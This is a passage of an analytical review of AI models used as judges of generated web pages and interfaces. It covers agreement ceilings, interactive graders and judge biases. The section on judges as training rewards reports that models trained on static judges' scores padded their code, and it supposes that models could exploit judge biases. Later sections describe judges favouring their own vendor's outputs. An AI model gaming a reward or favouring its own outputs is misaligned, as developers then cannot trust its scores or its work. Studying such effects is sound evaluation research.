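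Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles many raters, was 0.25. Agreement was highest on forms, at 72%, and lowest on screens such as logins, cameras and media players, at 54% to 57%. One designer chose "much better" in 0.2% of comparisons and another in 94%, so a strong rating may depend more on the rater than on the screen.

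Thirteen of the 20 raters came back to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some preferred light themes and others dark ones, some wanted decorative images that others found distracting, and they disagreed about how much a screen should show at once. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), a later study of the same data, reports that the returning raters kept 92.7% of their original choices. That suggests stable tastes more than careless clicking, although the raters could see their earlier choices, which may have encouraged consistency.

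*DesignPref* calls all the raters professional designers, but the later study says they ranged from students who had taken one design course to people who design at work. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in experience.

### The ceiling on a judge's accuracy

Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer screen A to screen B. Two people chosen at random agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

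while a judge that gives everyone the same verdict can match at most the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. If every pair split people 75 to 25, two people would agree 62.5% of the time and the best possible judge would match 75% of individual choices. If half the pairs split 50 to 50 and the other half 85 to 15, two people would agree about as often, but the best judge would match only 67.5%.

In the *DesignPref* votes, the majority's choice matched 66.9% of the weak preferences and 77.7% of the strong ones. About three quarters of the preferences were weak, so it matched about 70% overall. That is the ceiling for any single set of verdicts on these pairs, because none could match more of the preferences than the majority's choice does.

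On a test portion of the data, GPT-5 matched 57.7% of designers' individual choices and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 53.7%. Designers also disagree with one another, so 100% is too strict a standard. Even so, GPT-5 predicted a designer's choice less accurately than another designer's choice would have.

A benchmark can ask the judge to match the majority instead of each person, but a small panel's majority is itself partly chance. Suppose 60% of all designers prefer A, and a perfect judge always picks A. This is how often the judge would match the majority of a randomly chosen panel:

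| Panel size | Judge matches the panel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 101 | 98% |

With a panel of three, about a third of this judge's verdicts would count as errors. A larger panel fixes that, but the label then doesn't show that 40% of designers prefer B. Peng and colleagues suggest keeping that information by predicting how preferences divide across a population instead of naming one winner.

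### Which qualities models predict

Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM as a UI Judge*, compared models with a much larger group of people. They recruited 500 crowd workers to rate 30 interfaces, mostly professional designs, on nine qualities. For each quality, the workers marked their agreement with a statement such as "The UI is interesting" on a scale from 1 to 7. The models then saw pairs of interfaces and had to pick the one with the higher average human rating. The models are old, so the percentages matter less than the differences between qualities:

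| Quality | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 78.5% | 75.1% |
| Aesthetically pleasing | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| Memorable | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| Trustworthy | 61.8% | 58.9% |
| Uncluttered | 55.0% | 54.6% |
| Comfortable | 47.8% | 51.4% |
| Easy to use | 47.0% | 51.0% |

Both models did well on interest but no better than guessing on comfort and ease of use. Luera and colleagues suggest that ease of use depends on the user's technical skill, which a screenshot can't show. Ease of use also gave the models less variation to predict. Across the study's three groups of interfaces, its average rating ranged only from 6.20 to 6.21, while the average for interest ranged from 5.70 to 5.96.

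Accuracy was only slightly above 50% when the two interfaces had nearly equal human ratings and about 90% when their ratings differed most. Noise in the human ratings probably explains some of the errors on close pairs. Each rating is an average of nearly 400 responses, with a standard error of about 0.05 points, so chance can determine which of two similar interfaces is rated higher.

A judge's average score can also be close to the human average even when its scores don't reflect which interfaces people rated higher. For comfort, Claude's average was only 0.1 points below the workers' average, but its scores had no positive correlation with theirs across interfaces. For interest, its average was 0.7 points below theirs, but the correlation was 0.85.

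Appearance still seems harder to judge than more measurable properties. In *LongWebBench* (2026), which tests the generation of long web pages, automatic scores correlated with human judgments at 0.92 for page length but only 0.60 for visual style.

*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,395 web pages. Three professional designers rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including colour, typography and layout, and the researchers averaged the ratings that passed quality control. Seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave ratings that had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' ratings. AesExpert-7B, a model built to assess the beauty of images, reached only 0.13. Each average used ratings from at most three designers, so noise in the averages must lower these correlations somewhat.

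Deng and colleagues also added visual faults to good pages. Qwen3.8-Max gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original in 86.4% of cases, but it identified the damaged page about 80% of the time when shown both versions side by side. The identical scores were therefore not mainly due to an inability to detect the faults. A five-point scale leaves little room to reflect small faults, and comparing two outputs was easier than scoring one, as with WebDevJudge's pages.

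Even then, models often could not explain what was wrong. Claude Opus 5 was the best at identifying the damaged page, doing so in 91.1% of cases, but it correctly identified the page, the kinds of fault and all the affected areas in only 24.7%. Benchmark designers could use such a model to choose between two pages, but they would have little reason to trust its written criticism.

### Averages over many raters

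A ranking can still be useful when individuals disagree, because their differences in taste can average out over many votes, just as a judge's random errors do.

In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), eleven models designed screens for 84 products in Figma, a professional design program. Designers compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made them. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored every design three times, and the researchers averaged the nine scores. These averages agreed with the designers on 76.6% of comparisons when the judges used a detailed rubric, and on 65.6% when they gave only an overall score.

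That is higher than the ceiling in *DesignPref*, probably because many of the pairs were easier to judge. The models' win rates ranged from 14% to 78%, whereas *DesignPref* compared screens from two strong models.

The judges' ranking was better than 76.6% might suggest. In the published scores, only six of the 55 pairs of models are in the opposite order to the designers' ranking. In all six, both models won between 46.8% and 49.5% of their votes, so the designers barely distinguished them.

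Pooled preferences can predict what a new person will like. Peng and colleagues built a predictor from the choices of 19 raters and tested it on the twentieth. It was right 61.1% of the time with no information about that person and 62.1% after learning eight of their choices, so most of what it could predict was shared taste. In a separate test, 12 new users preferred screens chosen by the personalised predictor. But that test didn't include the pooled predictor alone, so it doesn't show how much the personal information helped.

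UI-Bench's ranking reflects the taste of its panel, which consisted mostly of English-speaking professionals. Jung and colleagues note that expert taste correlates only moderately with what ordinary users find appealing. More votes from similar people would make the ranking more precise, but no more representative of anyone else.

*Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviour instead of opinions to pick the winner of each pair of designs in WiserUI-Bench. The winner is the design that led to more user actions, which isn't necessarily the one people find more attractive.

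### Weights that people can inspect

An overall score also requires a choice about how much appearance matters compared with everything else. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) make that choice explicit in *WebCoderBench*, a benchmark of 1,572 real user requests. It scores each generated web application on 24 metrics in nine groups, such as code quality, visual quality and accessibility. Some scores come from fixed rules and the others from judges.

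To set the weights, they asked employees of a partner company to rank the nine groups by importance, then the metrics within each group. They received 899 responses and kept the 141 that had taken more than two minutes. Judging from the published weights, a group earned 8 points for each first place, 7 for each second place and so on down to 0 for last. Each group's weight was its share of all the points, and this was then divided among its metrics according to their weights within the group.

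Visual quality received 9.0% of the total weight. Developers gave it 8.6% and designers 20.8%, but only two designers took part, compared with 39 operations staff and 22 legal staff. The overall weight therefore reflects one company's workforce, with very little input from designers, who care most about appearance.

The method also records the order of people's priorities but not their strength. Someone who ranks visual quality first gives it 8 of their 36 points, even if they care about nothing else, so its share of all points can't exceed 22%.

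Liu and colleagues publish scores for each group, so readers can recalculate the ranking with the designers' weights, assuming the weights within each group stay the same. With those weights, GPT-5-High and GLM-4.5 remain first and second of the 14 systems. GPT-5-Codex-High rises from ninth to third because its pages scored well on appearance and its code scored very badly on maintainability, which the two designers ranked low.

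## Arena and Qwen: graders that operate the page

In WebDevJudge, an agent that clicked through the page did worse than judges that only read the code. Several teams then built interactive judges on stronger models in 2026 and tested how much operating the page improves a judge's verdicts.

### Choosing what to click

In interactive judging, an operator uses the page while software records the screen, and a judge then examines the recording, usually along with the page's code. The same model can be both operator and judge.

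In its October 2026 study, Arena compared three ways of operating a page. A step-by-step operator gets a current screenshot before choosing each action, so it can close an unexpected pop-up or go back to a button that behaved oddly, but it needs a model call for every action. A planned operator gets the first screenshot and the code, then writes its full list of actions in one call. If an early click opens a dialog that covers the next button, the remaining clicks miss their targets. Random clicking uses no model. A program lists the visible links, buttons and text fields, picks one at random, types a stock phrase if it picked a text field, and occasionally scrolls down.

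To compare these methods, Arena trained reward models, which learn from human votes to score an output, on recordings of up to 30 actions per page. These reward models saw no code:

| How the operator chose actions | Model calls per page | Agreement with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | 0 | 68.0% |
| Planned in advance | 1 | 69.0% |
| Step by step | up to 30 | 70.1% |

Each figure in the table comes from one selected reward model. The step-by-step figure averaged 69.0% over five training runs, so the gaps between them are uncertain, though step-by-step operation did best throughout Arena's experiments. It beat random clicking by more on games, 75.0% to 70.8%. A random click on an ordinary page often does something useful, but random key presses rarely get a game character very far.

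Games also create a timing problem, because a model may take several seconds to choose an action, and by then the character may have fallen off a ledge. Arena's software stops the game's clock between actions and normally runs it for half a second during each one. *Cookie-Bench*, from Baidu, also pauses the page while its operator chooses an action. The operator moves the mouse and types at human speed, because some controls respond differently to instant input.

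### Arena's 6,858 votes

Arena's test data come from its public site Code Arena, where voting works much as it did on WebDev Arena. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, the models plan before building an application, and the site logs every file they create or edit.

Arena took 6,858 pairs from July 2026. It removed ties, failed builds and pairs with nearly identical code, and kept only votes from people who spent one to ten minutes with the pages.

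GPT 5.6 Luna operated the pages step by step. Two judges then compared each pair in both orders, and Arena averaged the results. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with users 65.6% of the time from code alone, 67.6% with one screenshot added, and 69.1% with the recording added too. The screenshot accounted for more than half of the improvement, and the recording's 1.5 points were a net gain of about 100 pairs.

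GPT 5.6 Luna's agreement as a judge did not differ significantly between any of the kinds of evidence. Arena suggests that Luna is optimised for code and makes poor use of images. Only two judges were tested and only one improved, so a benchmark builder can't assume that a recording will help a different model.

The 69.1% is lower than the 83.5% that GPT-4.1 reached on WebDevJudge's pairs with a winner. But each of Arena's labels is one visitor's choice, and WebDevJudge's experts matched such votes only 77.4% of the time, even with ties excluded. Arena didn't measure how often two visitors would agree on the same pair, so the highest score a judge could reach is unknown.

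Removing failed builds probably made the recordings look less useful, because a judge reading the code can miss that a page doesn't load. The recordings still helped most for simulations and games, where behaviour matters most. Compared with code and a screenshot, they raised agreement by 2.8 points for simulations and 1.7 for games, averaged over the two judges and two versions of a reward model. Across all seven types of page, they significantly raised agreement in 14 of 28 comparisons, significantly lowered it in one and made no clear difference in 13.

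### What the trained judge learned from

Arena's main reward model starts from Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, and learns from 20,160 earlier votes. It gives each page a score $r$. Training adjusts the scores so that this formula gives a high probability to the page that the user chose:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If page A scores one point higher than page B, it should win about 73% of votes.

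With both code and step-by-step recordings, this model agreed with users 70.2% of the time according to the study's introduction, up from 68.2% with code alone, but 70.8% according to its results section. Both may be correct, because Arena trained some versions on all of a page's code and others on only its main file. The full-code version without recordings reached 69.7%, so the introduction's figures are probably for the main-file version and the 70.8% for the full-code version. If so, adding recordings raised agreement by 2.0 points for the main-file version and 1.1 points for the full-code version.

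The full-code comparison also put the recordings at a disadvantage, because the reward model could take in only about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) per page. About 10% of inputs reached that limit with code alone and 60% with a recording, so the recording often left less room for code.

A separate experiment on 3,327 pairs of games tested which part of the recording helped. A code-only reward model agreed with users 68.6% of the time. Adding only the operator's list of actions and written reasoning barely changed this (68.7%), while adding the video raised it to 70.2%, with or without the text. That the gain came from the video is reassuring, because judges in AgentRewardBench often accepted an agent's own description of events.

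Much of the benefit also came from the first few frames. For reward models without code, agreement rose from 64.4% with the first frame to 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with 26. A short session may therefore be enough to choose between two games, though it would miss faults that appear only later in play.

### Broken features in games

Arena's second test checks whether particular features work, using 222 versions of games that people had built with an AI agent over several rounds of feedback. For example, if a user complained that the player fell through the platforms, the test includes the requirement that the player can stand on them and labels it broken in that version. A feature counts as working if the user later confirmed the fix or stopped complaining. GPT 5.6 Luna extracted the requirements, and people checked them. The test has 323 broken features and 89 working ones.

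The judge received a list of requirements and marked each as working, broken or impossible to verify. These are the results for GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested:

| Evidence | Broken features identified | Working features identified | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 63.0% | 91.0% | 77.0% |
| Code and interaction | 71.1% | 92.1% | 81.6% |

Interaction helped the judge identify about 26 more broken features and one more working feature. Arena's reported accuracies match the last column, so they appear to be averages of the two rates. As a share of all 412 features, accuracy is about 69% from code and 76% with interaction. The average is the fairer measure here because a judge that called every feature broken would be right on about 78% of the 412 but would average only 50%.

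UI-TARS-1.5, the operator in WebDevJudge, marked 30% of working features as failed, while Sol did not confirm about 8%. The tests differ, but this suggests that newer operators can catch more faults without rejecting many more working features. In Arena's test, better models also identified more of the broken features when interacting with the page. Luna identified 65.2%, the mid-range Terra 68.0% and Sol 71.1%.

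Sol missed 29% of the broken features even with a list of requirements. Without the list, judges had difficulty finding the faults whether or not they could play the game. Users had found all these faults through play, so the test contains none that only a reader of the code would notice.

### Qwen's high rank correlation and low battle agreement

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes the static and interactive judges that Alibaba's Qwen team built to train its coding models.

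The static judge reads the page's code and looks at screenshots of the first view, the full page and the page with hidden sections opened. It scores each rubric item from 0 to 10. The rubrics average about 26 items per task, of which 38% concern function. According to its instructions, the judge can verify dynamic behaviour only from the code.

The Qwen team compared this judge with human annotations on 671 web tasks and eight models, using two of its own models as judges:

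| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Model pairs in the human order, of 28 (calculated) | Agreement on individual battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 24 | 40.4% to 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 25 | 34.2% to 36.1% |

The ranges cover a default and a stricter prompt. A battle is a comparison of two models' pages for one task.

Qwen3.6-Max's battle agreement was 34%, below the 50% that guessing would give if every battle had a winner and the judge always had to choose one. Yet it put nearly all the models in the human order, so the low figure must depend on ties. The study doesn't define battle agreement or explain how it counted ties.

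One possibility is that people often called ties and the judge rarely did. If people called a tie in 40% of battles and the judge never did, a judge that picked the right winner in 67% of the others would reach only 40% agreement. Another is that the judge gave many pairs equal or nearly equal scores. The stricter prompt spread the scores out and raised agreement by one to two points, which fits the second explanation.

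Eight models and 671 tasks make 18,788 possible pairs, but the study counts 15,698 battles. The count is the same for both judges and both prompts, so the missing pairs don't depend on the judge's scores. They could be pairs without a human verdict or some of the pairs people called ties.

The 34% to 41% therefore can't be compared with Arena's 69.1%, which excludes ties, and doesn't show that the judge is worse than chance. The rank correlation is easier to interpret but is a less demanding test, as the results for Han and Kim's judges showed. With only eight models, the difference between 0.81 and 0.905 is also small, amounting to one more pair of models in the right order.

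### Qwen's planned operator

All these agreement figures are for the static judge. *The Verification Horizon* gives no equivalent figure for the interactive judge, so the case for that judge rests on its stability and how well it works in training.

In the interactive judge, a planner receives the rubric and information about the page, such as its controls and the keys it responds to, and writes the full list of actions in advance. A browser program carries them out and records the results. The judge model then scores frames from the recording, together with the code, against the rubric. The Qwen team rejected step-by-step operation because it costs more and because an early mistake can affect every later action.

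To measure the judge's stability, the team repeated parts of the process five times on 300 tasks and expressed the results as Elo ratings, a chess system that turns wins and losses into points. Rescoring the same recordings moved a model's rating by up to 26 points, and no repeated stage moved it by more than about 30. Claude Opus 4.7 and a development version of Qwen3.7-Max were about 40 points apart, so one run would usually rank them correctly, but it could easily reverse two models 10 points apart.

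In the same experiment, both models' ratings rose by about 15 points when the planner received the rubric's checklist as extra input. More targeted actions probably reached working features that the original plan had never tried.

### Judges as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model builds many pages, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce pages like the high-scoring ones. A small bias in the judge can therefore have a large effect. If longer code tends to score slightly higher, training will keep pushing the model towards longer code, even when the extra code does nothing for the user.

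This happened with Qwen's static judges. Models trained on their scores wrote more and more styling code and JavaScript, while models trained with the interactive judge kept their output at a stable length and reached higher test scores. The Qwen team attributes the difference to the interactive judge relying on how the page behaves. That can't be the whole explanation, because this judge also reads the source code. The recording may have affected its scores more than the code did, or it may have shown that the extra code added nothing.

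For a cleaner comparison, Arena trained Qwen-3.5-9B to build web pages once with a reward model that read only the code and once with one that saw only recordings of random clicking. On 600 test requests, the interaction-based reward led to 35.7% less code, and failed builds fell from 18.7% to 11.5%.

Both rewards included the same penalties for failed builds, so they don't explain the gap. The reason may be that longer programs have more places to go wrong, but Arena did not test this. It trained one model with each reward, and a second run might have given a somewhat different gap.

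The pages that built were of comparable quality under the two rewards, so the advantages of the interaction-based reward were shorter code and fewer failures. Arena also reports that the model trained with this reward had a win rate 6.7 points higher than the original model's. That comparison covers only pages that built and displayed, and Arena's internal judge rather than people decided the winners.

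The Qwen team also used its interactive judge more simply, to choose training data. A model wrote four pages for each request, the judge chose the best, and the team trained the model on those choices. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence of improvement than a score from the judge, but the team did not try selecting pages with a static judge, which might have worked just as well.

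Interaction also helps an agent check its own repairs. Arena gave GPT 5.6 Luna games with known faults and let it make and check five rounds of repairs. Luna fixed 75.5% of the faults when it could play the game and 55.4% when it could only read the code. GPT 5.6 Sol played the games to make the final decision on each repair. Luna still did better with play than with code alone when Sol judged from the code instead, so the gain did not come only from using the same kind of evidence for repair and grading. Both percentages are probably too high, because Sol misses many broken features.

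An interactive judge can still have biases that a model would learn to exploit during training. For example, the model might learn to add animations to every button if the judge counts visible movement as a working feature. The Qwen team expects any fixed reward to become less useful as models improve, and argues that developers must keep updating their judges.

### Two other interactive graders

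Cookie-Bench's grader, called Cookie, first scores the page from a screenshot, error messages and a list of the page's elements. An agent then explores the page step by step while software records video and sound. A judge uses all the evidence to confirm or change the first scores only after the session ends.

Baidu's researchers had people rank pages by four models for 132 requests, which gives 792 pairs. They then removed parts of the grader to see how agreement changed:

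| Version of the grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Code only | 53.8% |
| Code and one screenshot | 56.7% |
| Interaction without a first impression | 57.8% |
| Interaction, with scores given at each step | 40.6% |
| Full process | 61.6% |

In Cookie-Bench, the full process gained 7.8 points over code alone and 4.9 over code with a screenshot. The corresponding gains for Gemini 3 Flash in Arena's study were 3.5 and 1.5. Cookie-Bench's larger gains may partly reflect chance, since 4.9 points is only about 39 pairs. The two studies' percentages are also not directly comparable, because Cookie-Bench keeps ties and counts it as agreement when both the people and the grader call a tie.

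Operating the page did not guarantee a better verdict. When the grader assigned scores during the session instead of afterwards, its agreement fell by 21 points, to well below that of the version that only read code. The researchers attribute the drop to early scores influencing how the grader interprets everything that follows.

The gain over a screenshot was also slightly larger for pages meant mainly for reading (5.5 points) than for interactive ones (4.6 points). If the benefit came only from testing buttons and forms, interactive pages would probably gain more. Some of the benefit may come from seeing more of the page, which a few extra screenshots could provide with less computation.

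In one of the benchmark's examples, Claude Opus 4.7 built a Super Mario game that scored 8 out of 10 for function on first inspection. Playing the game revealed a fault that the inspection had missed, because the agent found that Mario could not jump far enough to clear the first gap. The judge lowered the score only to 7, a small penalty for a fault that stops the player so early.

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che et al., 2026) tested a more elaborate grader. For each page that a model builds from scratch, the grader writes a checklist and keeps it fixed. The coding agent Claude Code then operates the page in a browser and writes small programs to check the results. If a test fails, the agent reads the page's code to find out whether the feature is broken or the test looked for the wrong element. It may correct how the test finds a button, but not what the button should do. This review of failed tests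 could prevent some of the false failures that hurt WebDevJudge's clicking agent.

Scores for generated pages correlated with human scores at 0.93 when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, 0.88 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.76 with Claude Haiku 4.5. These correlations are high, but they don't show how well the judge separates two good pages. Lei and colleagues also did not report a static judge's results on the same pages, so it is unclear how much of the 0.93 depends on operating the pages. On tasks that edited or repaired an existing page, a static judge's scores had correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 with human scores. Those tasks are more constrained, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of interaction.

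Only Cookie-Bench supports Arena's finding that interaction brings a judge closer to human preferences. WebCompass shows that an interactive judge can agree well with people, but it doesn't show whether a cheaper judge would too.

### Costs, missed features and interested developers

WebCompass's grader costs $4.66 per task with Opus, $2.34 with Sonnet and $1.02 with Haiku. Grading one model on all 1,526 tasks with Opus would cost about $7,100. Opus is cheaper than human review, but not by a huge factor. Careerflow's price for human grading of agents on Online-Mind2Web works out at about $12 per run, which covers more than one reviewer.

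Arena also names cost as one of the main obstacles. A step-by-step comparison of two pages can take 60 model calls before the judge begins, so Arena mostly used the cheaper Luna as its operator and clicked at random during training. For a leaderboard based on preferences, the 1.5 points that Gemini gained over a screenshot may not justify the expense. The expense is easier to justify when the benchmark must decide whether a feature works, or when the judge's scores will train another model.

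Using a cheaper operator can also cancel the advantage of recordings over code alone. Arena took reward models trained on GPT 5.4 Mini's recordings and tested them on recordings of the same games by Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker operator. Agreement fell by about 3 points, to below the level of reward models that saw only code. Part of the fall may have come from switching operators, because the reward models had learned from Mini's recordings, but a judge also cannot credit features that the operator never reached.

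The teams that built these graders also tested them and chose the simpler judges to compare them with. Most of the teams have a commercial interest in the results. Arena sells evaluation services, and Qwen uses its judges to improve its own models. Arena has released 6,390 of its pairs and 189 of its game versions, so outsiders can repeat much of its comparison with stronger static judges. Arena has not released its reward-model training data or the judge behind the 6.7-point gain.

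Qwen's human evaluation and automatic web benchmark are both internal. The best outside evidence comes from Code Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Qwen3.7-Max, which the team trained partly with the interactive judge, ranked fourth there at its release, behind only Claude models. But the judge was one part of a long training process, so the ranking can't show how much it contributed.

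## Self-preference, length, style and strictness across judges

A judge that operates the page has better evidence but can still be biased. It may favour pages from its own vendor's models, longer outputs or a particular style, or it may pass fewer outputs than people would. These biases are hard to spot because one vendor's pages may in fact be better, and a longer answer may contain more information.

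### Telling bias from quality

The simplest test of self-preference compares the scores a judge gives its own outputs with those it gives other models' outputs. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this test does not separate bias from quality, since a strong model deserves higher scores. The paper instead compares the judge's scores for its own outputs with trusted reference scores for the same outputs.

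This accounts for quality but not for errors that most judges share. If every judge likes cheerful answers more than people do, and model A writes cheerfully, then A's vendor's judge will overrate A, but so will all the others. Comparing the judge with unrelated judges separates the two effects. Suppose people prefer model A in 50% of pairs, unrelated judges in 54% and A's own vendor's judge in 60%. The vendor's judge exceeds people by 10 points, but 4 of those points are common to judges in general, so self-preference is

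$$(60-50)-(54-50)=6 \text{ points.}$$

If everyone saw the same pairs, the human figure cancels out and the result is 60 − 54, but the human figure still matters for interpreting it. If people had preferred A 60% of the time, the formula would again give 6 points, but the vendor's judge would match the human rate exactly and the unrelated judges would be underrating A. Evidence of self-preference is convincing only if the vendor's judge prefers A more often than both people and unrelated judges do.

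Without human labels, a study can only compare how a judge rates its own answers with how other judges rate them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, as well as their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge favoured its own answers, including judges whose answers ranked among the weakest.

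### Self-preference in written answers

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, made both comparisons. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of written answers in seven languages. One person labelled each pair on five criteria, such as truthfulness and overall quality, and twelve judges from 2025 or earlier did the same with the answers in both orders. Six judges from other vendors provided the baseline. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

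| Judge | Answers from | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 |

Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points, and the average over all twelve was about 4 points. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers but marked down GPT-4's, so subtracting one fixed number per vendor would not remove the bias.

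Self-preference averaged 5.7 points on overall quality and 5.3 on naturalness, but 1.7 on safety. Mikhailov and colleagues describe the first two as their most subjective criteria. People rated 95% of the safety comparisons as ties, which may have given judges fewer chances to favor their own outputs.

The choice of baseline judges could distort these figures. Two of the six, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, often failed to return a usable verdict and tended to pick whichever answer came first. When its verdicts are averaged over both answer orders, such a judge gives every model a win rate close to 50%, so it underrates good models. Any competent judge would then seem biased towards a good model from its own vendor. Baseline judges should therefore be about as capable as the judge under test.

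### Longer answers

PRIMEAPE's judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. The difference of 4.7 points is the judges' average length bias. Measured from an even split, the bias would be about 15 points, but about 10 of those reflect a preference that people share. The bias was 11.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In judgments of overall quality, it was absent when the two lengths differed by less than a quarter and reached 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long.

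The longer answers in these pairs also had different content. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (April 2026), which shares its title with the 2024 paper on keyword matching, instead used 50 pairs in which the longer answer was mostly a padded version of the shorter one. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. If there were no ties, a score of +0.40 would mean the judge chose the longer answer 70% of the time.

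Claude Sonnet 4 thus leaned towards longer answers in PRIMEAPE and slightly away from padded ones here. It may favour extra content but not filler, although −0.12 on 50 pairs is a difference of only six verdicts. All five judges could recognise when length mattered, choosing the complete version 88% to 100% of the time when Soumik cut an answer to about 40% of its length.

### Formatting and polish

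Soumik also showed the judges the same content as plain prose and as markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored only +0.10.

People may also find formatted text easier to read, so two annotators compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted side 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, while the other four judges exceeded the human rate by 17 to 40 points, equivalent to 5 to 12 pairs out of 30. The largest gap is convincing, but the smallest could be chance, especially with only two annotators.

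PRIMEAPE and the formatting study both concern text. Their results may apply when a judge reads an agent's closing message, but web pages differ because formatting is part of what the user asked for and a polished look can be a merit. A judge that favors polished pages shows style bias only if it gives polish more weight than people do.

In *WebCraftBench*, the grader disagreed with the human label on one of the 50 pairs of applications with the clearest score differences. One application in that pair looked polished but crashed when used for its main purpose, while the other looked plainer but worked. The person preferred the polished application. The grader preferred the working one, possibly because it scores appearance and usability separately. Human labels can therefore contain a style bias, and a judge that matched them perfectly would reproduce it.

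### Three judges of different strictness

A strict judge gives lower scores than other graders do, whoever made the output. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, measured differences in strictness with judges from three vendors. Their benchmark tests what models can infer from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. It has 522 tasks, each with a reference answer and a list of required criteria. The judge sees these and the model's answer, but not the picture. All three judges graded the same five models:

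| Tested model | Claude Opus 5 as judge | GPT-5.6 Terra as judge | Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 50.8% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.7% | 40.8% | 43.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 30.2% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.5% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 25.2% | 27.1% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored the models 2.4 points lower on average than the other two judges did. The order of the models was the same under every judge, but it could change if different judges graded different models. If GPT-5.6 Terra had graded Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 had graded itself, Fable 5 would have scored 30.2% and Opus 5 would have scored 31.5%, which reverses their order.

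To test for self-preference, Guo and colleagues compared each judge's score for a related model with the average of the other two judges' scores, then subtracted that judge's usual difference from the others. The result was −0.8 points for GPT-5.6 Terra judging GPT-6 Astra, +0.4 for Gemini judging Gemini, +1.1 for Claude Opus 5 judging Claude Fable 5, and −0.4 for Claude Opus 5 judging itself. These figures slightly understate any self-preference because the usual difference includes the related models. With only unrelated models in the baseline, the four figures become −1.0, +0.5, +1.3 and −0.2. One point is about five tasks, so none of these is clear evidence of self-preference.

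Guo and colleagues don't treat this as proof that vendor bias is absent. The result does fit PRIMEAPE, where self-preference was strongest on subjective criteria, because checking a short answer against a reference leaves little room for subjective judgment. Guo and colleagues compared the judges only with one another, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra was too strict or the other two were too lenient.

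*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) compares models' scores for charts and other data visualisations with those of human experts. The experts gave an average score of 3.13. GPT-5 (3.36) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.87) were more lenient, while Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.02) was slightly stricter than the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some others also gave many scores close to 4, which makes it harder to tell good charts from mediocre ones.

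Judges can differ much more in strictness on generated pages. When *WebCraftBench* replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as its judge, the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7 out of 100, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave them.

### Outside websites and model-made pages

Xue and colleagues argue that self-preference is limited when a judge looks at screenshots of outside websites. A company such as a shop or airline made the page, so the screenshot contains little of the agent's style for a related judge to favour. WebJudge also doesn't see the agent's reasoning or final answer, only its actions, and clicks and search terms carry little style.

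However, a judge that sees screenshots can still share the agent's misunderstandings. If an agent mistakes a "featured" list for a list of the latest products, a judge built on the same model may make the same mistake and pass the run. This would raise the vendor's score, just as a preference for the model's style would.

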